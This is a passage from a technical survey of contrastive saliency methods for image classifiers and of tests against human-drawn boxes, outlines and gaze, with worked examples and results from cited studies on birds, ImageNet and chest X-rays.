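A pixel that supports "boat" may support "ship" even more. CGI removes such a pixel's score from the "boat" map. Some researchers instead subtract the other classes' maps from the "boat" map, so the pixel may keep part of its score or count against "boat".

### Subtraction in place of competition

Gu, Yang and Tresp proposed an early contrastive method for layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation* (2018). For a photograph of a zebra and an elephant, the ordinary LRP maps for the two classes were the same and showed both animals. With the contrastive method, the "zebra" map showed only the zebra.

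The result depends on which classes the method subtracts. Wang and Wang (2022), in *Why Not Other Classes?*, describe two existing choices. Mean contrast subtracts the average map of all the other classes, so a hopeless candidate counts as much as a close rival. Max contrast subtracts only the map of the rival with the highest logit and ignores the rest. Their own method, weighted contrast, gives each rival a weight that depends on its logit. With Rⱼ(c) for the score of input value j for class c, the new score is

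Wⱼ(c) = Rⱼ(c) − Σₛ a(s) · Rⱼ(s),

where the sum runs over all classes s other than c, and the weights are a softmax over those classes:

a(s) = exp(S(s)) / Σₖ exp(S(k)), with k ≠ c.

The three-pixel example from the CGI section shows the difference. Its Gradient × Input scores are (3, 2, −1) for A, (1, 3, −2) for B and (−1, 1, 1) for C, and the logits are 4, 2 and 1. In the map for A, the weight of B is e²/(e² + e¹) = 0.731 and the weight of C is 0.269. The first pixel's score in this map is 3 − (0.731 × 1 − 0.269 × 1) = 2.54.

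| Method | Subtracted from A's scores | Map for A |
|---|---|---|
| CGI | Nothing, but A keeps only the pixels it wins | (3, 0, 0) |
| Mean contrast | Half of B's scores and half of C's | (3, 0, −0.5) |
| Max contrast | B's scores | (2, −1, 1) |
| Weighted contrast | 0.731 of B's scores and 0.269 of C's | (2.54, −0.46, 0.19) |

Weighted contrast changes the signs of two pixels that CGI leaves blank. The second pixel raises A's logit by 2 but B's by 3, so it favours B, A's main rival. The third pixel lowers A's logit by 1 and B's by 2. It also raises C's logit, but C has a small weight, so the pixel slightly favours A overall.

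Weighted contrast also responds gradually to changes in a rival's score. If B's score for the first pixel rose from 2.9 to 3.1 and the weights stayed the same, the pixel's score for A would fall from 1.15 to 1.00, whereas under CGI it would fall from 3 to 0.

Improbable classes also matter less in weighted contrast than in CGI. In a thousand-class network, CGI deletes a positive "boat" score if "toaster" has a higher one, even if the network gives "toaster" almost no probability. Weighted contrast would barely change that score, because the weight of "toaster" is close to zero.

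### The same map from the probability

Weighted contrast seems to need a map for every class, like CGI. But Wang and Wang prove that a single backward pass is enough if it starts from the softmax probability instead of the logit. The derivation starts with how the probability of class c responds to the logits:

∂P(c)/∂S(c) = P(c) · (1 − P(c)) and ∂P(c)/∂S(s) = −P(c) · P(s) for s ≠ c.

By the chain rule, the gradient of the probability with respect to the input is

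∇P(c) = P(c) · (1 − P(c)) · ∇S(c) − P(c) · Σₛ P(s) · ∇S(s).

The other classes share a total probability of 1 − P(c), and they share it in the proportions a(s). So P(s) = (1 − P(c)) · a(s), and substituting this gives

∇P(c) = P(c) · (1 − P(c)) · [∇S(c) − Σₛ a(s) · ∇S(s)].

The term in brackets is the weighted contrast of the gradients. Multiplying both sides by the input gives the same result for Gradient × Input. The result also holds for gradient × activation and for Grad-CAM without its final ReLU, because both are linear in the gradient. In *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, Cai (2025) writes Grad-CAM on the probability in a related form, as a weighted sum of differences between class maps.

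In the example, P(A) is 0.844, so the factor P(A) · (1 − P(A)) is 0.132. The factor is the same for every pixel, so it disappears when software rescales the map. But it becomes very small when the network is confident, and if the computer rounds the probability to exactly 1, the map is blank. The log-odds, log[P(c)/(1 − P(c))], avoid this problem because their gradient is the bracket without this factor.

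CGI has no such shortcut. It needs the highest and lowest score at each input value, and no single gradient contains them.

A gradient describes only small changes, and softmax can make large changes behave differently. The second pixel's score of −0.46 correctly implies that reducing the pixel a little raises the probability of A. Halving the pixel raises the probability from 0.844 to 0.859, but setting it to zero brings the probability back to 0.844. At zero, B's logit has fallen from 2 to −1, and C has become the main rival.

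### A shift common to all logits

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits. If we add the same function t(x) of the input to every logit, all probabilities stay the same, but every logit's gradient changes by ∇t. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that the training loss and its gradient don't change either, so training on that loss doesn't favor one version of the network over another. They conclude that a logit's gradient is meaningless on its own.

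The shift adds uⱼ = xⱼ · ∂t/∂xⱼ to the Gradient × Input score of input value j for every class. Weighted contrast cancels it, because the weights a(s) add up to one and don't change when all logits rise together:

[Rⱼ(c) + uⱼ] − Σₛ a(s) · [Rⱼ(s) + uⱼ] = Wⱼ(c).

The shift can change CGI's map even though the order of the classes at each pixel stays the same. This is because CGI first checks whether the chosen class's score is positive or negative and displays the score itself, and the shift can change both the sign and the value.

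In the three-pixel example, adding −2x₁ to every logit changes the first pixel's scores from (3, 1, −1) to (1, −1, −3) for A, B and C. A still has the highest score, but CGI now displays 1 instead of 3. Adding −4x₁ instead gives (−1, −3, −5). CGI keeps a negative score only if it is the lowest of the three, and C's is lower than A's. The CGI map for A therefore becomes (0, 0, 0), although the classifier's probabilities are unchanged for every image.

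After the shift, the logits are 0, −2 and −3, and each class's scores still add up to its logit, so completeness does not show which version to trust. The shift changes both the scores and the totals, which weakens Gupta and Arora's argument about votes, because that argument treats a pixel's score as a share of the class's total. One way to fix this would be to subtract the average score over all classes at each pixel before the competition. In the example, this gives A the map (2, 0, 0) with or without the shift.

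Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, applied such a shift to a VGG19. They added up the activations in the top left cell of the last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10 and added the result to every logit. The network's probabilities stayed the same, and so did the Grad-CAM maps computed from them, but in their examples the maps computed from logits marked the top left corner instead of a football or a dog.

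The position of the false mark is a little surprising because standard Grad-CAM averages the derivatives, which would turn this shift into an equal extra weight for every feature map and brighten all strongly active cells. Local derivatives would produce a mark confined to the corner, so the implementation may have differed from the standard formula. In either case, the map changes without any change in the predictions.

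This matters even for networks that nobody has tampered with, because training does not determine the shift. Yet maps from the logits of ordinary networks often show the object. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that the logits also contain an implicit model of what images of each class look like. When they trained networks to bring this model closer to the real distribution of images, the gradients became more structured and more explanatory. A logit map may therefore show what is typical of a boat as well as what made the network choose "boat" over "ship".

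### Tests on photographs of birds

Wang and Wang tested weighted contrast on images where the network gives appreciable probability to two classes. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025) repeated part of this work in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, using a VGG-16 with batch normalisation, fine-tuned on CUB-200, a collection of photographs of 200 bird species. They included only photographs in which the second most probable species had a probability above 0.1.

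For each photograph, they kept either the positive or the negative regions of a map sharp and blurred the rest, blurring the same number of pixels for both versions of a method. They then measured each species' share of the two leading species' combined probability. Before blurring, the average shares were 0.712 and 0.288. "Linear approximation" is another name for gradient × activation, and the Grad-CAM maps had no final ReLU:

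| Regions kept sharp | Grad-CAM | Weighted Grad-CAM | Linear approximation | Weighted linear approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive for the first species | 0.747 | 0.858 | 0.695 | 0.789 |
| Negative for the first species | 0.428 | 0.271 | 0.419 | 0.274 |
| Positive for the second species | 0.461 | 0.759 | 0.560 | 0.738 |
| Negative for the second species | 0.402 | 0.199 | 0.390 | 0.211 |

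The third row shows the largest difference. Keeping the regions that support the second species raised its share from 0.288 to 0.461 with ordinary Grad-CAM and to 0.759 with the weighted version. For linear approximation, the figures were 0.560 and 0.738. The original experiment had similar results, with 0.406 and 0.776 for Grad-CAM.

Even the increase to 0.461 may be weak evidence about ordinary Grad-CAM. If blurring removed all the evidence, neither species would have an obvious advantage, and the average share would probably be near 0.5. The last row supports this reading. Keeping only the regions that count against the second species should lower its share. The share fell to 0.199 with the weighted version but rose to 0.402 with ordinary Grad-CAM.

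However, the test favours weighted contrast. How two classes split their combined probability depends only on the difference between their logits, and when these two classes hold most of the probability, weighted contrast is close to the gradient of that difference. Eriksson and colleagues say it seems obvious that a map computed from the probability will do better when the probability is also used to score it. As in other deletion tests, the blurred photographs are also unlike the images the network was trained on.

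The advantage nearly disappears when one species dominates. On photographs where the second species had a probability below 0.1, the first had an average share of 0.985. Keeping the first species' positive regions gave a share of 0.981 with ordinary Grad-CAM and 0.979 with the weighted version. The two methods still differed when keeping its negative regions, with shares of 0.442 and 0.351 respectively. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that subtraction changes little in these cases because the maps of many improbable species largely cancel out in the weighted sum and the gradients of dominant classes tend to be larger.

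Eriksson and colleagues could not reproduce the appearance of Wang and Wang's original heat maps. Wang and Wang reported that ordinary maps had much larger positive than negative areas, but Eriksson and colleagues found the opposite in all the photographs they displayed. They suspect that the two teams drew the maps differently. Both teams found that mean contrast maps look almost the same as ordinary Grad-CAM maps, and that max contrast gives the two leading species exactly opposite maps.

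### Logits or probabilities

Gupta and Arora, by contrast, had poor results with softmax gradients. This may be because they wanted maps that go blank when the weights are random, which weighted contrast would not produce at the pixels. The difference between random gradients is also random and rarely exactly zero, so the bird would remain as visible as in ordinary Gradient × Input maps.

Wang and Wang's observations fit this explanation. They found that contrast hardly changes how pixel-level maps look, because the image itself dominates them. They tested pixel-level methods numerically, by changing every input value slightly in the direction of a gradient's sign. The weighted gradient raised the probability and the accuracy most. When Eriksson and colleagues repeated the test, the ordinary gradient mainly raised the logit. These results confirm that the two gradients describe different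 outputs, but they don't show that a person can learn more from either as a heat map.

The wider advice on whether to use logits or probabilities is contradictory. In *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023), Lerma and Lucas generally favour probabilities, including for integrated gradients, but they suggest logits for Grad-CAM because the gradients of the probability can vanish. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) reports that CAM methods do better on probabilities and methods based on integration do better on logits.

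Part of the disagreement may come from different goals. Wang and Wang conclude that maps from logits localise the object better, while maps from probabilities focus on what distinguishes the classes. A user might prefer the logit to see where the network detected a boat, but needs a contrast between the classes to see why it classified the image as "boat" instead of "ship".

### Grad-CAM against a chosen rival

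*Contrastive Explanations in Neural Networks* (Prabhushankar, Kwon and colleagues, 2020) modifies Grad-CAM to explain why a network predicted one class rather than a particular rival, such as a spoonbill rather than a flamingo. The method computes the cross-entropy loss as if the rival were the correct class, and uses the gradient of this loss to weight the feature maps. In the paper's example, ordinary Grad-CAM highlighted the spoonbill's body, while the contrastive map highlighted its neck, which is shorter than a flamingo's.

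This method is closely related to weighted contrast. The loss for a rival q is −log P(q), and by the derivation above its gradient is

(1 − P(q)) · [Σₛ a(s) · ∇S(s) − ∇S(q)],

where the sum and the weights now cover every class except q. This is the weighted contrast for q with its sign reversed. If the predicted class has almost all the probability, its weight is close to one, and the bracket is roughly the gradient of the predicted class's logit minus that of the rival's.

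The formula also explains why the map shows the evidence against the prediction when the user names the predicted class as its own rival. For a photograph of a bull mastiff and a cat, Prabhushankar and colleagues found that this map marked the cat.

They also computed the maps of the bull mastiff against all 999 other ImageNet classes. Against most of them, the map highlighted the dog's face, since almost any feature of a dog distinguishes it from a golf ball or a minibus. Against a boxer, a similar breed, it highlighted the snout. A contrastive map is therefore most informative when the other class is similar. The evidence is a selection of images, without scores for how well the maps identify the distinguishing features.

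*Finer-CAM* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) deliberately compares the target class with similar classes. It replaces the target's logit S(c) with S(c) − γ · S(d), where d is a similar class and γ sets the strength of the comparison. By default, γ is 0.6, and the method averages the weighted feature maps over the three most similar classes before applying the ReLU. On a photograph of a blue grosbeak, Grad-CAM mainly marked the blue body, which the grandala, a similar bird, also has, while Finer-CAM marked the wings, where the two species differ.

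The subtraction has to come before the ReLU. If a cell scores −1 for the target and −2 for the rival, subtracting first gives a positive result, but applying the ReLU to each map first turns both scores into zero. Zhang and colleagues found that subtracting finished maps produced noisy results.

They used vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and let every patch exchange information with the others, so the results may not carry over to convolutional networks. With one of these networks on CUB-200, Finer-CAM and Grad-CAM had the same deletion score, 0.024. Finer-CAM did better on the relative drop, a measure that Zhang and colleagues proposed, which is the fall in the target's probability minus the fall in the most similar class's probability. With the top 5% of pixels masked, the relative drop was 0.112 for Finer-CAM and 0.101 for Grad-CAM.

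The relative drop measures the same difference that Finer-CAM uses to build its map, so a small improvement is weak evidence. The improvement also depends on which class the target is compared with. On another bird collection, using the second most probable class raised the relative drop from 0.174 to 0.198, but using the fourth brought no improvement. Zhang and colleagues add that Finer-CAM often fails when the classifier is wrong, and that it may offer no advantage over Grad-CAM when no other class resembles the target.

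A γ below one also means that Finer-CAM removes only part of a shift common to all logits. At 0.6, 40% of the shift remains. Piland, Sweet and Czajka (2025), in *DiffGradCAM*, subtract a full-strength summary of the other logits, which removes the shift completely. They tried the mean, the maximum and the log-sum-exp, a smooth version of the maximum:

S(c) − log[(1/(C − 1)) · Σₛ exp(S(s))],

where C is the number of classes and s runs over all classes except c. This equals the log-odds of class c plus a constant, so its gradient is exactly Wang and Wang's weighted contrast.

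Piland and colleagues designed their method to resist passive fooling, in which someone trains a network to produce misleading maps without changing its accuracy. They fine-tuned ImageNet networks so that the maps would mark the image borders. They report that the mean version resisted this better than Grad-CAM and matched Grad-CAM's maps on unmodified networks. The match is unsurprising, since mean contrast hardly changed the maps of birds either, but it means that the version they recommend for ImageNet does little to separate similar classes. Subtraction protects a map only from changes common to all the logits, so an attacker who trained the network against the contrastive map itself might still succeed.

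## Comparison with boxes and outlines drawn by people

Many image collections include boxes or outlines that people drew around the objects. Researchers can compare an attribution map with these without altering the images or the network, so the test takes little computation. However, a faithful map can fail the test, as the map that marks the water does.

### Points, overlaps and shares

The pointing game measures the share of maps whose highest value falls inside an annotated object of the chosen class. The rest of each map doesn't affect the result.

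Overlap measures look at a whole region. The experimenter keeps the part of the map above some threshold and computes its intersection over union (IoU) with the annotation:

IoU = (area in both the region and the annotation) / (area in at least one of them)

Suppose the boat covers 20% of the photograph, the region covers 40%, and their overlap covers 16%. The IoU is 16 / (20 + 40 − 16) = 0.36, although the region contains four fifths of the boat. If the annotation is a box, the experimenter draws a box around the region and usually counts it as correct if the IoU of the two boxes is at least 0.5.

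Other measures don't require choosing a threshold. One is the share of positive score inside the annotation, as in the grid pointing game. Another is relevance rank accuracy, the fraction of the K top-scoring pixels that lie inside the outline, where K is the number of pixels the outline contains. For a boat that covers 20% of the photograph, random scores would get about 0.20 on both. Pixel average precision uses every possible threshold and is higher for maps whose regions cover much of the object and little else.

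### Grad-CAM's original results

Selvaraju and colleagues tested Grad-CAM on ImageNet's localisation task, where an answer is correct only if both the class and the box are right. They kept the parts of each map above 15% of its maximum and drew a box around the largest connected region. The last column below follows from the other two:

| Method | Wrong class | Wrong class or box | Correct box when the class is right |
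|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, VGG-16 | 30.4% | 61.1% | 56% |
| c-MWP, VGG-16 | 30.4% | 70.9% | 42% |
| Grad-CAM, VGG-16 | 30.4% | 56.5% | 62% |
| CAM, altered VGG-16 | 33.4% | 57.2% | 64% |

Grad-CAM had the lowest total error, but its small lead over CAM came from its better classifier. CAM placed slightly more boxes correctly when the predicted class was right. The plain gradient was also combined with GrabCut, a program that uses a photograph's colours to extend a rough selection to an object's edges.

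In the pointing game, Grad-CAM scored 70.6% and c-MWP, an earlier method that passes probabilities backwards through the network, scored 60.3%. These scores aren't comparable with those from the ordinary game because Selvaraju and colleagues changed the rules. They computed maps for the network's five most probable classes, and a map for an absent class counted as a hit if its values stayed below a threshold.

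### Later gains over CAM

Weakly supervised object localisation means locating objects with a network trained using only class labels. CAM is the standard starting point, but *CAM Back Again* (2024) notes that its maps tend to mark small, distinctive parts of objects. If a map marks only a bird's head, the box drawn from it will overlap poorly with a box around the whole bird. Researchers therefore tried to spread the maps over more of the object, for example by hiding parts of the training images. Reported accuracy rose from 49.4% to 62.3% on the CUB-200 bird photographs and from 43.6% to 48.7% on ImageNet.

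Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, called these improvements illusory. The methods were supposed to work without location labels, but researchers had used them to choose settings, and some had compared settings on the test images. Choe and colleagues gave every method the same small set of annotated images for tuning, tried 30 random combinations of settings for each, and tested the best combination on separate images. They used the best threshold for each method and ignored classification errors.

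The longer journal version, *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2020), reports these averages over three networks. Scores are percentages, based on boxes for ImageNet and on outlines for the other two collections:

| Method | ImageNet | CUB-200 | OpenImages | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 62.4 | 70.8 | 60.5 | 64.5 |
| CutMix | 62.2 | 69.8 | 60.1 | 64.0 |
| ADL | 61.7 | 69.6 | 57.2 | 62.7 |
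| Network trained on the tuning images | 65.6 | 85.0 | 66.4 | 72.3 |
| Centred blob | 48.9 | 55.9 | 46.7 | 50.5 |

CutMix came closest to CAM among the later methods. ADL, which had set both of the records above, was almost two points behind.

Unequal tuning was only one reason the earlier gains disappeared. Two of the later methods classified images better than CAM but localised objects worse, and the older measure combined classification with localisation. Fixed thresholds also distorted the results. A method that spreads its scores more widely has a larger region above a fixed threshold, which may fit the object better, even though CAM would produce an equally good box with a lower threshold. The training schedules also differed, and Choe and colleagues did not measure how much each factor contributed.

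The network in the fourth row learned object locations from the annotated images that the other methods used only for tuning. It outperformed them, so for someone who can annotate a few images per class, training a network on those annotations is probably a better way to find objects than using attribution maps.

Choe and colleagues also explain why even a perfect map of the evidence may not match an outline. Suppose a photograph is 90% likely to belong to the class "duck" given a patch that shows a duck's head, 60% likely given a patch of water, and 40% likely given a patch that shows a duck's foot. Any threshold low enough to include the foot also includes the water. They suggest adding training photographs of water without ducks, which would make water weaker evidence. This would improve the outline by changing what the network learns, not by making the map more accurate.

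### Pixel gradients in the same test

The journal version also tests several gradient methods on OpenImages, using the same trained networks as for CAM:

| Method | VGG | Inception | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 59.2 | 63.6 | 58.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 58.6 | 57.3 | 56.7 |
| Plain gradient | 55.6 | 55.1 | 53.7 |
| SmoothGrad | 49.1 | 48.3 | 39.6 |

The paper's text gives slightly different averages but the same ranking. All three networks end in average pooling and one linear layer, so CAM's results also apply to Grad-CAM before its ReLU.

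Choe and colleagues blurred the gradient maps heavily before scoring them, because more blurring improved the results up to a point. CAM still led after the blurring had removed the maps' fine detail, but it beat integrated gradients on VGG by only 0.6 points. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the image, did worse than the centred blob on ResNet-50.

Choe and colleagues did not test Gradient × Input. Integrated gradients is normally the most similar method, but they describe their version as an average of gradients and do not mention the usual multiplication by the input. Their results are therefore only indirect evidence about Gradient × Input, and even less direct evidence about CGI.

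### Chest X-rays

Radiologists can outline signs of disease on an X-ray, and a doctor might use an attribution map to find them. *SHAMSUL* (2023) compared Grad-CAM maps with expert outlines for several conditions. The highest average IoU was 0.234, for an enlarged heart. If a map with this IoU covered the whole outline, its marked region would be more than four times as large as the outline. *SHAMSUL* reports that the maps covered much broader areas than the outlines in the examples it examined, and that in one case of lung opacity the map missed the relevant area entirely.

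*Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020) tested eight attribution methods on two image collections, one with outlines and one with boxes. It measured how well the maps localised abnormalities, whether they changed when the network's weights were randomised, and how consistent they were between networks. Every method failed at least one of these criteria, and all of them did worse than networks trained to locate abnormalities. Five methods failed the randomisation test on the collection with outlines, and two failed it on the collection with boxes. The study recommends a detection or segmentation network for finding abnormalities, which agrees with the results on ordinary photographs.

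*Assessing the validity of saliency maps for abnormality localization in medical imaging* (2020) combined two of these tests on X-rays of patients with pneumonia. It measured how randomising the weights and labels affected the maps' overlap with the boxes, which is a useful control for overlap scores.

*CheXseg* (2021) trained a segmentation network on both Grad-CAM maps and expert outlines. The network closed 57.2% of the gap in average IoU between the best method without expert outlines and radiologists. This figure measures the network's performance, not that of the Grad-CAM maps, but it suggests that the maps are more useful as rough training material than as finished outlines.

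The CheXseg network also had a higher IoU than the radiologists for three conditions, including atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung), where its IoU was 156% higher. Radiologists may disagree about where a diffuse abnormality ends, and when they do, even a competent radiologist's outline overlaps poorly with the reference. The network's higher IoU therefore does not necessarily mean that it locates the disease better. A map's IoU is hard to interpret without knowing how well a second radiologist would do.

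### Where people look

Some studies use records of human gaze instead of outlines. Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM maps from a network that answers questions about images with maps of where people looked to answer the same questions. The rank correlation averaged 0.136 over 1,374 image-question pairs, which is weak but higher than the zero expected from random maps.

*Comparing radiologists' gaze and saliency maps generated by interpretability methods* (2021) found that, by one correlation measure, one network's maps matched a radiologist's gaze almost as well as another radiologist's gaze did. By a different measure, the radiologists matched each other clearly better. The Grad-CAM maps matched gaze best when they gave equal weight to all abnormalities, including those the patient did not have. The study suggests this is because radiologists have to check for every abnormality.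 Their gaze shows where they searched, which can differ from where they found evidence for a diagnosis.

Zhukov, Benois-Pineau and Giot (2022), in *Evaluation of Explanation Methods of AI*, compared explanation maps from a ResNet-50 with records of which parts of 50 everyday photographs people brought into focus with a mouse while exploring them freely. They concluded that FEM, a method from their own research group, outperformed Grad-CAM.

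FEM marks the cells where each of the last feature maps is unusually active, weights each feature map by its average activation, and adds up the results. It uses neither a gradient nor the final layer, so the map is the same for every class and wouldn't change if the final layer were randomised. If such a map matches human gaze better than Grad-CAM does, that doesn't show which evidence the network used for a particular class. The match may only mean that people and late feature maps both respond to prominent objects.

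### Eleven networks in 2026

In *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, Cedro and Chlebus (2026) tested nine convolutional networks and two vision transformers. They used two collections of chest X-rays, with outlines of COVID-19 infections and pneumothorax (air around the lung), and one collection of pet photographs. Their five attribution methods included Grad-CAM and integrated gradients but not Gradient × Input or CGI.

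The table gives relevance rank accuracy, averaged here over the nine convolutional networks. The outlined share is also roughly the score of a random map:

| Images | Outlined share of the image | Grad-CAM | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 X-rays | 0.181 | 0.267 | 0.220 |
| Pets | 0.297 | 0.387 | 0.348 |
| Pneumothorax X-rays | 0.014 | 0.017 | 0.026 |

Both methods beat a random map by a small margin in all three collections. Grad-CAM does better on the first two, where the outlines are large, and integrated gradients does better on pneumothorax. The average pneumothorax outline covers 709 pixels, while a single cell of a ResNet's last feature maps corresponds to 1,024 pixels, so Grad-CAM could hardly trace it.

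Larger networks did not reliably produce better maps. The largest network came first in only 11 of 90 statistical comparisons between networks of different sizes. The highest Grad-CAM score on pets was 0.458, from a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet.

Cedro and Chlebus also propose dual-polarity precision, which averages the share of positive score inside the outline with the share of negative score outside it. Integrated gradients had values close to 0.5 everywhere. If positive and negative scores have the same distribution, the same share a of each lies inside the outline, and the measure equals [a + (1 − a)] / 2 = 0.5 whatever a is. Values near 0.5 therefore suggest that the method's positive and negative scores mostly occur in the same places.

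Grad-CAM has no negative scores, so it can reach at most 0.5. Cedro and Chlebus compare its results with a baseline of zero, but a uniform positive map would score half the outlined share of the image, or about 0.149 for pets. On pets, Grad-CAM averaged 0.187 across the convolutional networks and scored 0.155 and 0.158 on the two transformers. Its lead over an uninformative map is therefore much smaller than its lead over zero, and its results can't be compared directly with those of integrated gradients.

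Each task has only two classes, so adding CGI to this study might reveal little about competition. In a pointing game with many classes, CGI would select the same point as Gradient × Input unless another class had a higher score at the strongest point on the Gradient × Input map.

### Why smooth maps do well

Suppose a boat covers a fifth of a 224 × 224 pixel photograph. Each pixel on the boat has a true score of 0.1, and every other pixel has a true score of zero. A pixel-level method adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each score. By a rough calculation, the highest of the 50,176 scores falls on the boat only about 28% of the time. If we average the same scores over squares of 32 × 32 pixels, the noise shrinks to about 0.03, and the highest square is almost always on the boat. The coarse map therefore does far better in the pointing game, even though it contains no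 information that the fine map lacks.

Here, the averaging reveals a real signal. But smooth maps can also score well without a real signal, as the centred blob does both here and in insertion tests. Maps with scattered pixels are at a disadvantage when software draws a box around the largest connected group, because that group may be tiny even if most of the pixels are on the object.

Grad-CAM also benefits from feature maps that respond to objects in general. If a photograph contains only a boat, almost any positive weighting of those maps may highlight the boat, so a good overlap with a hand-drawn box or outline is weak evidence that the weights for "boat" are right.

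Cedro and Chlebus acknowledge that smoothness may favour Grad-CAM, but point out that feature permutation, another coarse method, behaved differently. Feature permutation swaps patches of 16 × 16 pixels between images and measures the effect on the network's performance. It averaged 0.320 on pets with the convolutional networks, below integrated gradients, so coarseness alone doesn't guarantee a high score.

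### The right object for the wrong reason

A high localisation score shows that a map is useful for finding objects in similar images, but not that the network relied on what the map marks. *Saliency-Bench* (2023), a collection of datasets and software for testing such maps, therefore measures alignment with annotations separately from faithfulness to the network. Selvaraju and colleagues tested faithfulness by covering patches of PASCAL VOC photographs and recording how the class score changed. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.254 with the Grad-CAM maps, so even a map that often finds the object may be a poor guide to how much each part of it matters.

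Annotations can also be too broad to reveal a fault. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a VGG-16 to distinguish doctors from nurses on image search results in which 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. The network misclassified several female doctors and male nurses, and Grad-CAM showed that it relied on faces and hairstyles. After the researchers added more female doctors and male nurses to the training images, accuracy on new images rose from 82% to 90%. A box around a nurse includes the face, so a map of this biased network would have counted as a hit in the pointing game.
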